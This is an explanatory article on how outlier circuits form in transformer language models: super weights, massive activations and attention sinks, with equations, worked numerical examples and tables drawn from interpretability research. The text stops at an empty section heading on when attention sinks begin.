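# How outlier circuits form and stabilise during the training of transformer language models, and what is still unknown

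## What an outlier circuit is and which questions about its training are open

An outlier circuit is a chain of extreme numbers inside a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A few unusually large weights produce a few enormous internal values, and those values draw much of the model's attention to one uninformative token, usually the first in the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, uses the name for this chain. The circuit forms during training without anyone designing it, in models of many sizes and families. The survey, published in April 2026, describes that process as largely unexplored.

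### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

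As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have written since. A number that one layer writes stays until a later layer writes its negative. Each coordinate of the vector is called a channel. LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 Meta model used in much of the research on outliers, has 4,096 channels.

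Elhage and colleagues also point out that this additive structure gives no channel a special status. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Yet outliers occur in two or three fixed channels, so their cause must be something that treats channels individually. Normalisation and the optimiser, both described below, are candidates.

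Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The attention part consists of several heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ and turns the results into attention weights with the softmax function:

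$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, which another matrix maps into the residual stream. The denominator makes the weights for each token add up to one, so the head must distribute its full attention even if no earlier token is relevant. The sum in the denominator runs only over $m \le i$ because the causal mask prevents a token from attending to later tokens. As a result, the first token can attend only to itself, but every token can attend to it.

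In Llama-type models the feed-forward part computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The up- and gate-projections expand the vector, and the down-projection brings it back to the size of the residual stream. Row $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ alone decides what this part adds to channel $j$. Together with the matching rows of the attention output matrices, such rows are the writer weights of the channel.

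Most current models use a pre-norm design: each part reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the unnormalised original. The usual normalisation is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2}.$$

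The $g_i$ are learned gains, one per channel, and $n$ is the number of channels. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Multiplying the whole input by a constant doesn't change the output, so the output depends on the proportions between channels but not on their overall scale. A pre-norm design therefore doesn't directly cap the size of a channel, but one huge channel makes the normalized values of the others very small. For example, if a token has 4,096 channels, with one at 2,622 and all others at 0.2, its RMS is about 41. Before the gains apply, the large channel becomes 64 and every other channel becomes about 0.005.

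### How training sets the weights

All the matrices start out random. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and a loss function measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that followed. The gradient of the loss shows which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss. Developers save copies of the model during training, and researchers need these checkpoints to watch a circuit form.

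The rule that turns gradients into weight changes is the optimiser. Much of the argument about outliers concerns AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. In the form that *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) gives, one step is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{V}+\varepsilon} + \lambda W\right).$$

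$M$ is a running average of the gradient, $V$ a running average of its square, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All operations apply to each entry separately. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$, called preconditioning, removes the gradient's typical size from the step, so an entry with tiny gradients that always have the same sign moves about as far as an entry with large gradients that are equally consistent. The term $\lambda W$ shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, so a weight can stay very large only if the gradient part of the step keeps moving it away from zero.

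The form above multiplies the decay term by the base learning rate, but the algorithm as Loshchilov and Hutter wrote it does not, so the same $\lambda$ can produce very different amounts of decay in different papers. Settings that developers choose before training starts, such as $\eta$ and $\lambda$, are called hyperparameters.

### How the outliers came to light

Researchers found the pieces of the circuit separately, over about four years, and mostly while working on something else.

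*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) examined how much can be cut from BERT and its relatives, an earlier family of transformers that fill in masked words. These models were known to tolerate heavy pruning, but RoBERTa depended heavily on two channels. Zeroing those channels' 48 normalisation parameters, out of more than a hundred million parameters in the model, raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85, whereas zeroing 48 random ones left it at 2.00. BERT-type models normalise after each residual addition (post-norm), and in them the outliers appeared as unusually large LayerNorm parameters.

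A year later the problem surfaced in engineering. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, wanted to run large models with 8-bit integers in place of 16-bit numbers, which halves the memory. The simplest method, absmax quantisation, scales a whole table of numbers $X$ so that its largest entry becomes 127 and then rounds:

$$X_{\text{int8}} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{127}{\max|X|}\,X\right).$$

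In 8-bit quantization, a single outlier sets the scale for all the other values. The method worked tolerably well on models of 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters but failed at 13 billion, where it raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss; a value of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.) Dettmers and colleagues traced the failure to "outlier features", which are channels with large values at many tokens. In models of about 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence contained about 150,000 such values, all in six channels. Keeping those channels in 16 bits and the rest in 8 restored the original perplexity.

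Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, noticed the role of the first tokens while trying to reduce the memory that models need for long conversations. They kept the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning. Most heads sent a large share of their attention to these tokens, which Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks. They argued that because softmax makes attention weights sum to one, a head must send the attention it does not need somewhere, and the first tokens are visible to almost all the others.

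*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) then examined the residual stream of the sink tokens. In LLaMA2-7B the largest value was 2,622 and the median about 0.2. The paper loosely defines a massive activation as one that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of them for a given text. Setting those four to zero at the layer where they first appear made perplexity infinite, but fixing them at their average values left it unchanged at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these activations being present, even though their values carry almost no information about the text.

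Massive activations occur at very few tokens, unlike the outlier features of Dettmers and colleagues, which are large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues applied both definitions to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features, respectively, none of which shared a channel with a massive activation.

The last piece was a weight, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) described in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. Zeroing a single entry in a down-projection matrix of Llama-7B raised perplexity on a standard web corpus from 7.08 to 763.65, while zeroing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger, raised it only to 7.57. They called the entry a super weight and published the coordinates of such entries for nine models, with at most six per model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports the same collapse in all five models it tested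 at the published coordinates, and confirms that size alone does not identify a super weight.

### Three kinds of outlier in one model

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares outliers and sorts them into three kinds, each with a test based on a threshold of 1,000.

A weight outlier is an entry more than 1,000 times the average magnitude of its row. An example in LLaMA2-7B is the entry at row 2533, column 7890 of the second layer's down-projection. Yu and colleagues list the same entry as the model's super weight.

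An activation outlier exceeds the average magnitude of the layer's output by the same factor. In LLaMA2-7B, the outliers are in channels 1415 and 2533, where Sun and colleagues had found the massive activations. The super weight writes into channel 2533. An and colleagues also count extreme values at the input of the down-projection as activation outliers.

An attention outlier is a token whose total attention, summed over all the tokens that attend to it, exceeds 1,000 times the average total. In LLaMA2-7B, half of these outliers were the initial token and another 40.5 percent were full stops. The attention weights from each token add up to one, so the average total is always exactly one, and no token in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens can qualify. A more practical measure is the sink rate, the share of heads whose average attention to the sink token exceeds a set threshold.

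### Why the outliers matter

Outliers stretch the range that a low-precision format has to cover, which leaves less precision for the other values. Sun and colleagues report that the largest value in one LLaMA2-7B layer's output is 2,622 and the hundredth-largest is 10.6. Under the absmax formula, one 8-bit step would be about 20.6, so every value below about 10.3 would round to zero, leaving only about a hundred nonzero values. Engineers can work around this, for example by using separate scales for separate blocks or higher precision for the outliers, but each method adds complexity. Su and colleagues also cite work in which the extreme tokens made training less stable.

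Outlier circuits also matter because changing a single parameter can stop a model with billions of them from working, so anyone who compresses or edits models has to know where such parameters are. The same fragility appears in newer mixture-of-experts models, which divide the feed-forward part into many small networks, the experts, and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a tiny group of experts that such models cannot work properly without. In one case that Su and colleagues report, removing three of 6,144 experts destroyed the attention sinks and left the model producing repetitive text.

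### What the survey lists as unexplored

All of these experiments intervene on finished models. They show that the outliers exist and that the model depends on them, but not how training produced them. Su and colleagues make this point in their section on outlier circuits, writing that the training dynamics that align weight, activation and attention outliers "remain largely unexplored". They name three open questions: when during training the circuits emerge, how they stabilise or evolve across optimisation steps, and which hyperparameters most strongly influence their development. They call for studies that follow the formation of a circuit through training.

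None of the three questions has a single answer. The circuit has several parts that may emerge at different times, so the question of when it forms has to be asked of each part. "Stabilise" could mean that the activations stop growing or that the circuit settles on one token and a fixed set of channels, and one might happen long before the other. The survey doesn't name candidate hyperparameters. Learning rate and weight decay are the obvious ones because they appear in the AdamW formula, though choices of architecture may matter as much.

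Some earlier work had already touched on the questions that the survey calls "largely unexplored". In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues pretrained a small BERT model, saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and saw the outlier parameters begin to diverge after roughly 50,000 steps. That was one run of a post-norm model without a causal mask, so it is weak evidence about why outliers in a modern model settle on the first token. Papers published since the survey are more relevant. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) separates the part of an AdamW step that enlarges massive activations from the part that restrains them, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) follows their growth and later decline under weight decay. These papers address parts of the survey's list, so its claim has to be checked one question at a time.

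## How the circuit works in a trained model

The chain begins with the first token, which can attend only to itself because of the causal mask. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces what follows from this in seven Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with most of the detailed measurements taken on LLaMA2-7B. Its account goes from extreme weights to extreme activations to the attention sink, and other papers have tested several of these steps.

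### How the first token reaches the trigger direction

For a later token, the output of an attention head depends on which earlier tokens it attends to. For the first token the softmax has only one term, so the attention weight is exactly one and the whole attention part reduces to

$$\mathrm{Attn}(\tilde h_1) = \sum_i W_O^{(i)} W_V^{(i)}\,\tilde h_1 = W_{VO}\,\tilde h_1.$$

Here $\tilde h_1$ is the normalised vector of the first token, and $W_V^{(i)}$ and $W_O^{(i)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $i$. These matrices are fixed after training, so each early attention layer applies the same linear map to the first token of every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, these maps turn the token's vector towards the "trigger direction" $s_\star$, to which an early feed-forward block responds very strongly.

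Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first in the input. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary entries did so, and the share was at least 98 percent in all seven models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings (the starting vectors that the model learns for each token) had hardly moved from their random initial values. At later positions, the same vocabulary entries rarely developed massive activations.

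Full stops and line breaks, the other common sink tokens, become sinks because the early layers process them much as they process the first token. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned gains of RMSNorm, so they are unusually large after normalisation. In many early heads they then attend mostly to themselves, and so pass through nearly the same linear map as the first token. However, *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that initial and later tokens reach their large size by different computational paths. The paper also approximates each layer by a matrix and finds that its leading singular vector, the input direction that the matrix stretches most, predicts the sudden growth, which independently supports a directional trigger.

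To test the role of self-attention, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, altered the causal mask of LLaMA2-7B so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself. They left the mask for later tokens unchanged. The token at index 10 became a sink, and the same happened in Llama-3-8B. Being unable to attend to other tokens is therefore enough to make a token a sink, even if it isn't first in the text.

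Li and colleagues explain this through variance. A later token's attention output is an average over many value vectors, and averaging pulls outputs towards a common mean. The first token's output is not averaged, so it stands out. To test this, they took an ordinary token's attention output and multiplied its deviation from the mean output by a growing factor, which turned the token into a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not. The next block therefore responds to more than size, which is consistent with a trigger that depends on direction. The mask experiment can't distinguish the variance explanation from the one based on a fixed linear map, because an isolated token both avoids averaging and passes through that map.

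### The amplifier

The feed-forward block that follows multiplies two projections of its input, and this is where the extreme values come from. For large positive inputs the SiLU function returns almost exactly its input, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the relevant tokens are in this range. The output in channel $k$ is then

$$\mathrm{FFN}(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,\big(w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\!\cdot\tilde h\big)\big(w_{\text{up}}^{(i)}\!\cdot\tilde h\big) = \tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h,$$

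where $w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ and $w_{\text{up}}^{(i)}$ are the rows of the gate- and up-projections that feed hidden unit $i$. The matrix $S_k$ collects all these products in symmetric form:

$$S_k = \tfrac12\big(U_k + U_k^\top\big), \qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} w_{\text{up}}^{(i)\top}.$$

In most channels no eigenvalue of $S_k$ stands out. In the few channels that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and its eigenvector is the trigger direction. Keeping only that eigenvalue gives the rank-one approximation

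$$\tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h \approx \lambda_k\,(s_\star\!\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, n\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the trigger direction. The last step uses the fact that a vector of $n$ channels has length $\sqrt n$ after RMSNorm, leaving out the gains. (The paper prints $\sqrt n\cos\theta$ in its last line, apparently a misprint, since it does not follow from the squared term above it.)

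The square makes the block extremely selective about the input's direction. Suppose $\lambda_k$ is 1 and $n$ is 4,096. A vector pointing in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the trigger, and the formula then gives about 1. At a cosine of 0.8, it gives about 2,620. Both inputs have the same length, so the difference comes entirely from the angle. An input pointing opposite to the trigger would produce almost nothing, because SiLU returns nearly zero for strongly negative inputs.

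A large $\lambda_k$ requires a hidden unit whose gate and up rows are long and nearly parallel, and a large down-projection entry that connects this unit to channel $k$. Li and colleagues found such a unit, number 7890, in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, and call units of this kind super neurons. Its gate and up weights have exceptionally large norms, and only the first token both aligns with the gate and produces a large value through the up-projection. Most of the unit's outgoing weights are close to zero, but one of the few large ones connects it to channel 2533.

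That weight is the super weight of LLaMA2-7B. The quadratic form explains why a single weight can matter so much, because it is the last factor in a product whose other factors are already large. The form also suggests why size alone is a poor guide to importance, since a large down-projection entry multiplies only a small value if the first token does not strongly activate its hidden unit. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at about 1.20, exceed those in OLMo-1B, at 0.83, yet *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that zeroing the top two in the Qwen model changed nothing.

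All the affected channels share nearly the same trigger direction, so they become large together, in ratios that their eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ fix.

### The plateau and the cancellation

The residual stream is a running sum, so the large values persist until a later block cancels them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention and feed-forward parts as separate blocks, which gives LLaMA2-7B 64 of them. The spike enters at block 4, the feed-forward part of the second layer. The following blocks add amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller to the same channels, so the values barely change until block 62, which adds values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, the spike enters at block 14, and blocks 70 and 72 remove it. Wang and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to negative eigenvalues in the late layer. When the input to such a layer has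 a large component along the relevant direction, the layer outputs a large component in the opposite direction.

### What normalisation does to the spike

The attention heads in between read only a normalised copy of the spike, and a worked example shows how much the normalisation changes. Take a token with 4,096 channels, one at 1,000 and all others at plus or minus 1. Its RMS is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1000^2 + 4095}{4096}} \approx 15.7.$$

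After division by 15.7, the large channel is about 63.9 and every other channel is about 0.064 in magnitude. The other channels still hold whatever information the token carried, but together they account for only 0.4 percent of the vector's squared length. Two such tokens with unrelated small channels have a cosine similarity of about 0.996, whereas it would be close to zero without the large channel.

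Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the same collapse in LLaMA2-7B, where the vectors of different spike tokens differ before the amplifier and are almost parallel after it. Li and colleagues measured the normalised first token one layer later, with the learned gains included. Channel 2533 had a magnitude of 1.257 and the average channel 0.0048, a ratio of about 260. Without gains the large channel would be near 64, so it must dominate the vector despite a gain of only about 0.02.

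The next step is the key. A head computes it by multiplying the normalised vector by the key matrix $W_K$, so if only the channels in a small set $C$ matter,

$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx \sum_{c \in C} \tilde h_c\, W_K[c],$$

where $W_K[c]$ is the part of the matrix that reads channel $c$. Two or three such parts can span at most two or three dimensions, and because the ratios between the large channels are nearly fixed, the sum hardly varies even within that space. Across texts and sink tokens, Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that the sink keys of a head typically occupy one or two dimensions, in heads with room for 128.

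To get attention weights, the example needs a head. Let its keys have 128 dimensions, and let $W_K$ have the usual scale at which the key of an ordinary token has a length of about $\sqrt{128}$. The sink key then has about the same length, since one channel at 64 contributes as much as 4,096 channels at 1 whose contributions partly cancel. Now suppose that every query has a component of 8 along the sink key's direction, and that ordinary keys score zero on average. The sink's score is $8 \times 63.9/64 \approx 8.0$. For the last token in a text of 100 tokens, the softmax gives the first token a weight of

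$$\frac{e^{8.0}}{e^{8.0} + 99} \approx 0.97,$$

which leaves about 0.0003 for each of the others. The table repeats the calculation for other spike sizes, with the same head.

| Large channel before RMSNorm | Large channel after | Other channels after | Share of squared length | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 2.4% | 3% |
| 100 | 53.9 | 0.54 | 71% | 90% |
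| 1,000 | 63.9 | 0.064 | 99.6% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 64.0 | 0.0064 | nearly 100% | 97% |

In this example, almost all of the effect on attention comes as the spike grows from 10 to 100. Growth from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the attention weight by only about 0.05 percentage points. The sink therefore doesn't obviously explain why a spike would reach the thousands, so the cause must lie elsewhere in training.

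### How heads use the constant key

A key that never changes becomes a sink only in heads whose queries point towards it. In sink heads, ordinary queries are closer to the sink key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, but this is not true in other heads. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this with a t-SNE plot, which is weak evidence because t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully when it reduces data to two dimensions. Li and colleagues measured the alignment more directly in the layer after the amplifier. For each head, they compared the sink key with the principal direction of the query matrix, the direction in which queries vary most. In heads where the two were closely aligned, nearly every token's query had a positive dot product with the sink key. The preference for the first token in these heads is therefore built into their weights and does not depend on the text.

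The value vector of the sink token goes through the same bottleneck. It is approximately the large normalised channel multiplied by the value-matrix weights for that channel. If those few weights are small, the value vector is small for every text, however large the activation was. This effect is called the value-state drain. In the example above, suppose the sink's value vector has a length of 0.1 and ordinary value vectors have a length of about 11. A head that puts 97 percent of its attention on the sink then adds a vector of length about 0.1, roughly a hundredth of what it would add by attending fully to one ordinary token.

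A head can therefore output almost nothing by attending to a sink with a small value vector, even though the softmax makes its attention weights sum to one. Li and colleagues credit Bondarenko and colleagues with the interpretation that sinks and massive activations help a head perform a "no-operation". When a query strongly matches an ordinary key, that key's score can exceed the sink's, and the head becomes active again. If the sink's value vector is not small, the head adds the same vector at every token that attends to the sink, which acts as a bias term.

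### Breaking the chain on purpose

On this account, massive activations should work as constants, and a 2024 experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues supports this. LLaMA2-7B failed when they set its massive activations to zero, but worked as before when they fixed them at their average values.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* tests an earlier step in the chain. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the amplifier is split across three experts: number 68 in layer 1, number 92 in layer 2 and number 82 in layer 3. In mixture-of-experts models, a router decides which experts process each token, and it gives these three exceptionally high scores for the first token. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert in the model exceeded 64. The experiment skipped these three experts whenever the router chose them. The controls instead skipped three random experts,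 drawn either from the whole model or from the same layers.

Without the three experts, the massive activations disappeared. Attention to the first token fell by roughly 90 percent in layer after layer, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.70 to 59.86. Average accuracy over nine standard benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 55.0 percent, while both controls stayed within 0.2 points of the original. The losses were far larger when the model reasoned at length before answering. Its average over five harder benchmarks fell from 69.4 to 4.0 percent, and its scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell from 80 and 73 percent to zero. DeepSeek-R1, another mixture-of-experts model, also lost its reasoning ability when its super experts were removed. Its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so perplexity can understate how much a model depends on the circuit.

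The same paper compares these results with earlier work on models that have an undivided feed-forward part. An and colleagues, and Su and Yuan in *KVSink* (2025), described the same sequence of weight, activation and attention outliers in those models, usually starting in a single layer.

Removing the super experts breaks every later link at once, so the experiment can't show which broken link causes the damage. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the links' effects. Zeroing the super weight of Llama-7B reduced the massive activation by 75 percent and lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. They then left the weight at zero but restored the activation by hand at the layer where it first appears. If the weight mattered only through that activation, accuracy should have recovered fully. They report that it rose to 50.1 percent, recovering a little over two fifths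 of the loss.

Even that recovery figure may be too high. On two of the seven tests, the restored model's scores match the original's to the second decimal (56.93 and 70.01), while its other scores remain far below. The matches look like a copying error, and without those two tests the recovery is about 31 percent. On either figure, a large part of the super weight's effect does not pass through the one activation. One possible route is through all the other tokens, where the weight also multiplies its hidden unit.

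Without the super weight, the model defaulted to tokens that are frequent in any text. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. With the super weight removed, the most likely next token was "the", at 9.0 percent. Across 500 prompts, the removal raised the probability of a comma about tenfold and that of a full stop about fivefold.

### One layer or several

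Two papers from May 2026, the super-neuron account of LLaMA2-7B and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), narrow down where the circuit starts. The second argues that a single "massive emergence layer" in each model produces the massive activations. This is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-4B, the layer was the same for mathematics, logic, general knowledge and free text, and for inputs of ten tokens or more than a thousand.

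Shi and colleagues attribute part of the growth within that layer to the normalisation before the feed-forward block. It has its largest gains on channels where the first token is already strong, so that token enters the block larger than the others. When they removed this normalisation, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. When they instead removed the feed-forward block, a smaller massive activation still emerged in the middle layers and faded before the end of the network.

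That second result weakens the claim in the paper's title that one layer creates the activation. If the activation can appear without that layer, other layers must be able to produce some of it. The layer positions also suggest that one or a few early layers are responsible, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, layer 7 is also the block that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, they found that two blocks, layers 4 and 5, build up the spike, and Qwen3-30B-A3B needs three layers.

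The attention maps in Shi and colleagues show a clear sink in the layer after the massive activation appears, as the chain predicts. But the sink is already partly visible in the emergence layer itself, where attention runs before the feed-forward block. So at least in Qwen3-4B, some attention to the first token does not depend on the full spike. Shi and colleagues suggest that the first token's direction has already become rigid by then.

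They also report, as a puzzle, that massive activations seem to appear again in the last two layers. These layers may simply be cancelling the earlier spike. Most of their plots show only the norm of each layer's output, so a layer that writes a large negative number to cancel the spike would look the same as one that creates a new spike.

### One circuit or several

GPT-2, released in 2019, reaches the same result with different parts. It has two features that Llama models lack: a learned vector for each position, which it adds to the token's embedding, and a learned bias, a constant vector added to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show that the sink depends on both. With the query bias $b_Q$ written out, the score that a token gives to position $j$ contains the term

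$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K),$$

which does not depend on the token that is attending. It raises or lowers position $j$ for all of them equally. For the first position this term is far larger than for any other.

The first layer's feed-forward network turns the position vector of the first token into a vector with three extreme channels (138, 378 and 447), each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The key matrices of later layers connect these channels to the query bias with unusually large weights, so the first position gets a high attention score whatever the text contains.

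Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of the circuit on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first position.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero in all layers | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
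| Processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point (control) | 0.557 |
| Embedding of the first token set to zero (control) | 0.561 |
| All feed-forward parts skipped | 0.283 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |
| Key weights for the three extreme channels set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random channels set to zero (control) | 0.563 |

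If each token spread its attention evenly, the measure would be about 0.034. Swapping the processed position signals therefore removes the sink at the first position entirely, and the controls show that neither the first word nor the raw position vector is responsible. Removing the query bias still leaves 45 percent of the attention, and removing the key weights for the three extreme channels leaves 65 percent, so GPT-2 must have other routes to the same sink. Skipping every feed-forward part disturbs the model in so many ways that the fall to 0.283 is weak evidence about the effect of the first one in particular.

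None of these parts is necessary in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to models that form sinks without a query bias, without any feed-forward parts and without any encoding of position. Llama models have no position vector to distinguish the first token at the input, so the causal mask distinguishes it instead. They also have no query bias, so the query matrix has to supply the constant component that GPT-2 gets from its bias. Some models form sinks without massive activations.

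The outlier circuit works in the same three steps in GPT-2 and the Llama models. Something distinguishes the first token early on, a feed-forward block turns that distinction into very large activations in a few channels, and later heads combine the resulting fixed key with a constant part of their queries. The neuron, the layer and even the source of the distinction can differ between models, so at the level of individual weights "the outlier circuit" is a family of circuits.

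## When each part appears during pretraining

In a forward pass through a trained network, the circuit runs from weights to activations to attention. The parts don't have to form in that order during training, because each training step adjusts all the weights. To determine when a part forms, researchers need a rule for deciding whether it is present. Published estimates for the attention sink range from about 1 billion training tokens to more than 50 billion, but they are based on different rules and different models.

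Attention sinks are mostly established during pretraining. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared four models before and after the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The sink rate of LLaMA2-7B was 92.5 percent before and 92.9 percent after. Mistral-7B changed the most, falling from 97.5 to 88.3 percent.

### Deciding whether a head has a sink

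Gu and colleagues average the attention that the first token receives from all $T$ tokens of a text:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}.$$

They count a head towards the sink rate if its $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.3, though they concede that they have no principled way to choose this threshold. They also fix the text length $T$ at 64 tokens, because the score depends on it. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.074 on 64 tokens but only 0.007 on 1,024.

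The sink rate also depends on the input text. If the input is a single repeated token, the sink rate of LLaMA2-7B drops to zero, because every position has the same internal state as the first and attention is spread across all of them. On random tokens, the rate in Mistral-7B is 75.2 percent.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, counts a head as a sink head if the last token gives the first token more than 30 times the attention it gives an average other position, and if none of five other patterns (such as attending to the previous token) scores higher. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 mostly random tokens. At that length, a head can meet the 30-times threshold with about 10.5 percent of the last token's attention on the first token. Xu's rule can therefore detect a sink much earlier in training than Gu and colleagues' rule.

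Any such cutoff can make a gradual change look abrupt. If every head's attention to the first token rose steadily from 8 to 13 percent between two checkpoints, Xu's count would go from none of the heads to all of them.

### Measuring the size of the activations

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* takes several measurements at the sink token. Separation is the largest channel magnitude divided by the median. Isolation is the largest ratio between neighbouring channels ranked by magnitude, which shows whether a few channels stand apart from the rest. The third measure is the token's RMS. The table gives all three for two invented tokens with 1,000 channels each.

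| Channel magnitudes, largest first | Separation | Isolation | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 81, 73 and so on down to 1; all others 1 | 100 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| 100, 90, 81; all others 1 | 100 | 81 | 5.1 |

Separation does not distinguish these tokens, though only the second has a distinct group of outliers. Whether the outliers in Pythia-410M form early or late depends on the measure. Separation has largely settled by about step 10,000, while isolation starts near 1 and is still rising when training ends at step 143,000, by which point it is about 17. Pythia is a family of models that EleutherAI released with 154 checkpoints each for studies of this kind.

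Separation can also be misleading because its denominator, the median activation, changes during training. In one layer of a model with 51 million parameters, the ratio climbed throughout the run to about 400, even though the largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then fell. The ratio kept rising because the median fell faster. To use invented numbers, if the largest activation fell from 80 to 60 while the median fell from 0.4 to 0.15, the ratio would double from 200 to 400 even though the largest activation had shrunk by a quarter.

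Fixed thresholds avoid dividing by a value that changes during training, but they fail in small models. The usual cutoff of 100 for a massive activation can't be used to date when one appears in Pythia-14M, because the model's largest activations stay below 100 even though they are clearly much larger than the others in their layer.

### Steps or tokens

The comparison also depends on whether training time is measured in steps or tokens. One step covers about 49,000 tokens in the 51M model, 1 million in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, 2.1 million in Pythia and OLMo 1B, and 4.2 million in OLMoE. The activation in the 51M model peaks at step 20,000, after about 1 billion tokens. Gu and colleagues saw sinks begin between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 1 to 2 billion tokens. The activation peak therefore comes at least ten times later than the start of the sinks when measured in steps, but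 no later when measured in tokens.

Training progress can be measured in steps, which count the optimiser's updates to the weights, or in tokens, which count the text the model has seen. Neither unit is clearly the right one. Most of the timings below are in tokens because the checkpoint studies report them that way.

### When attention sinks begin

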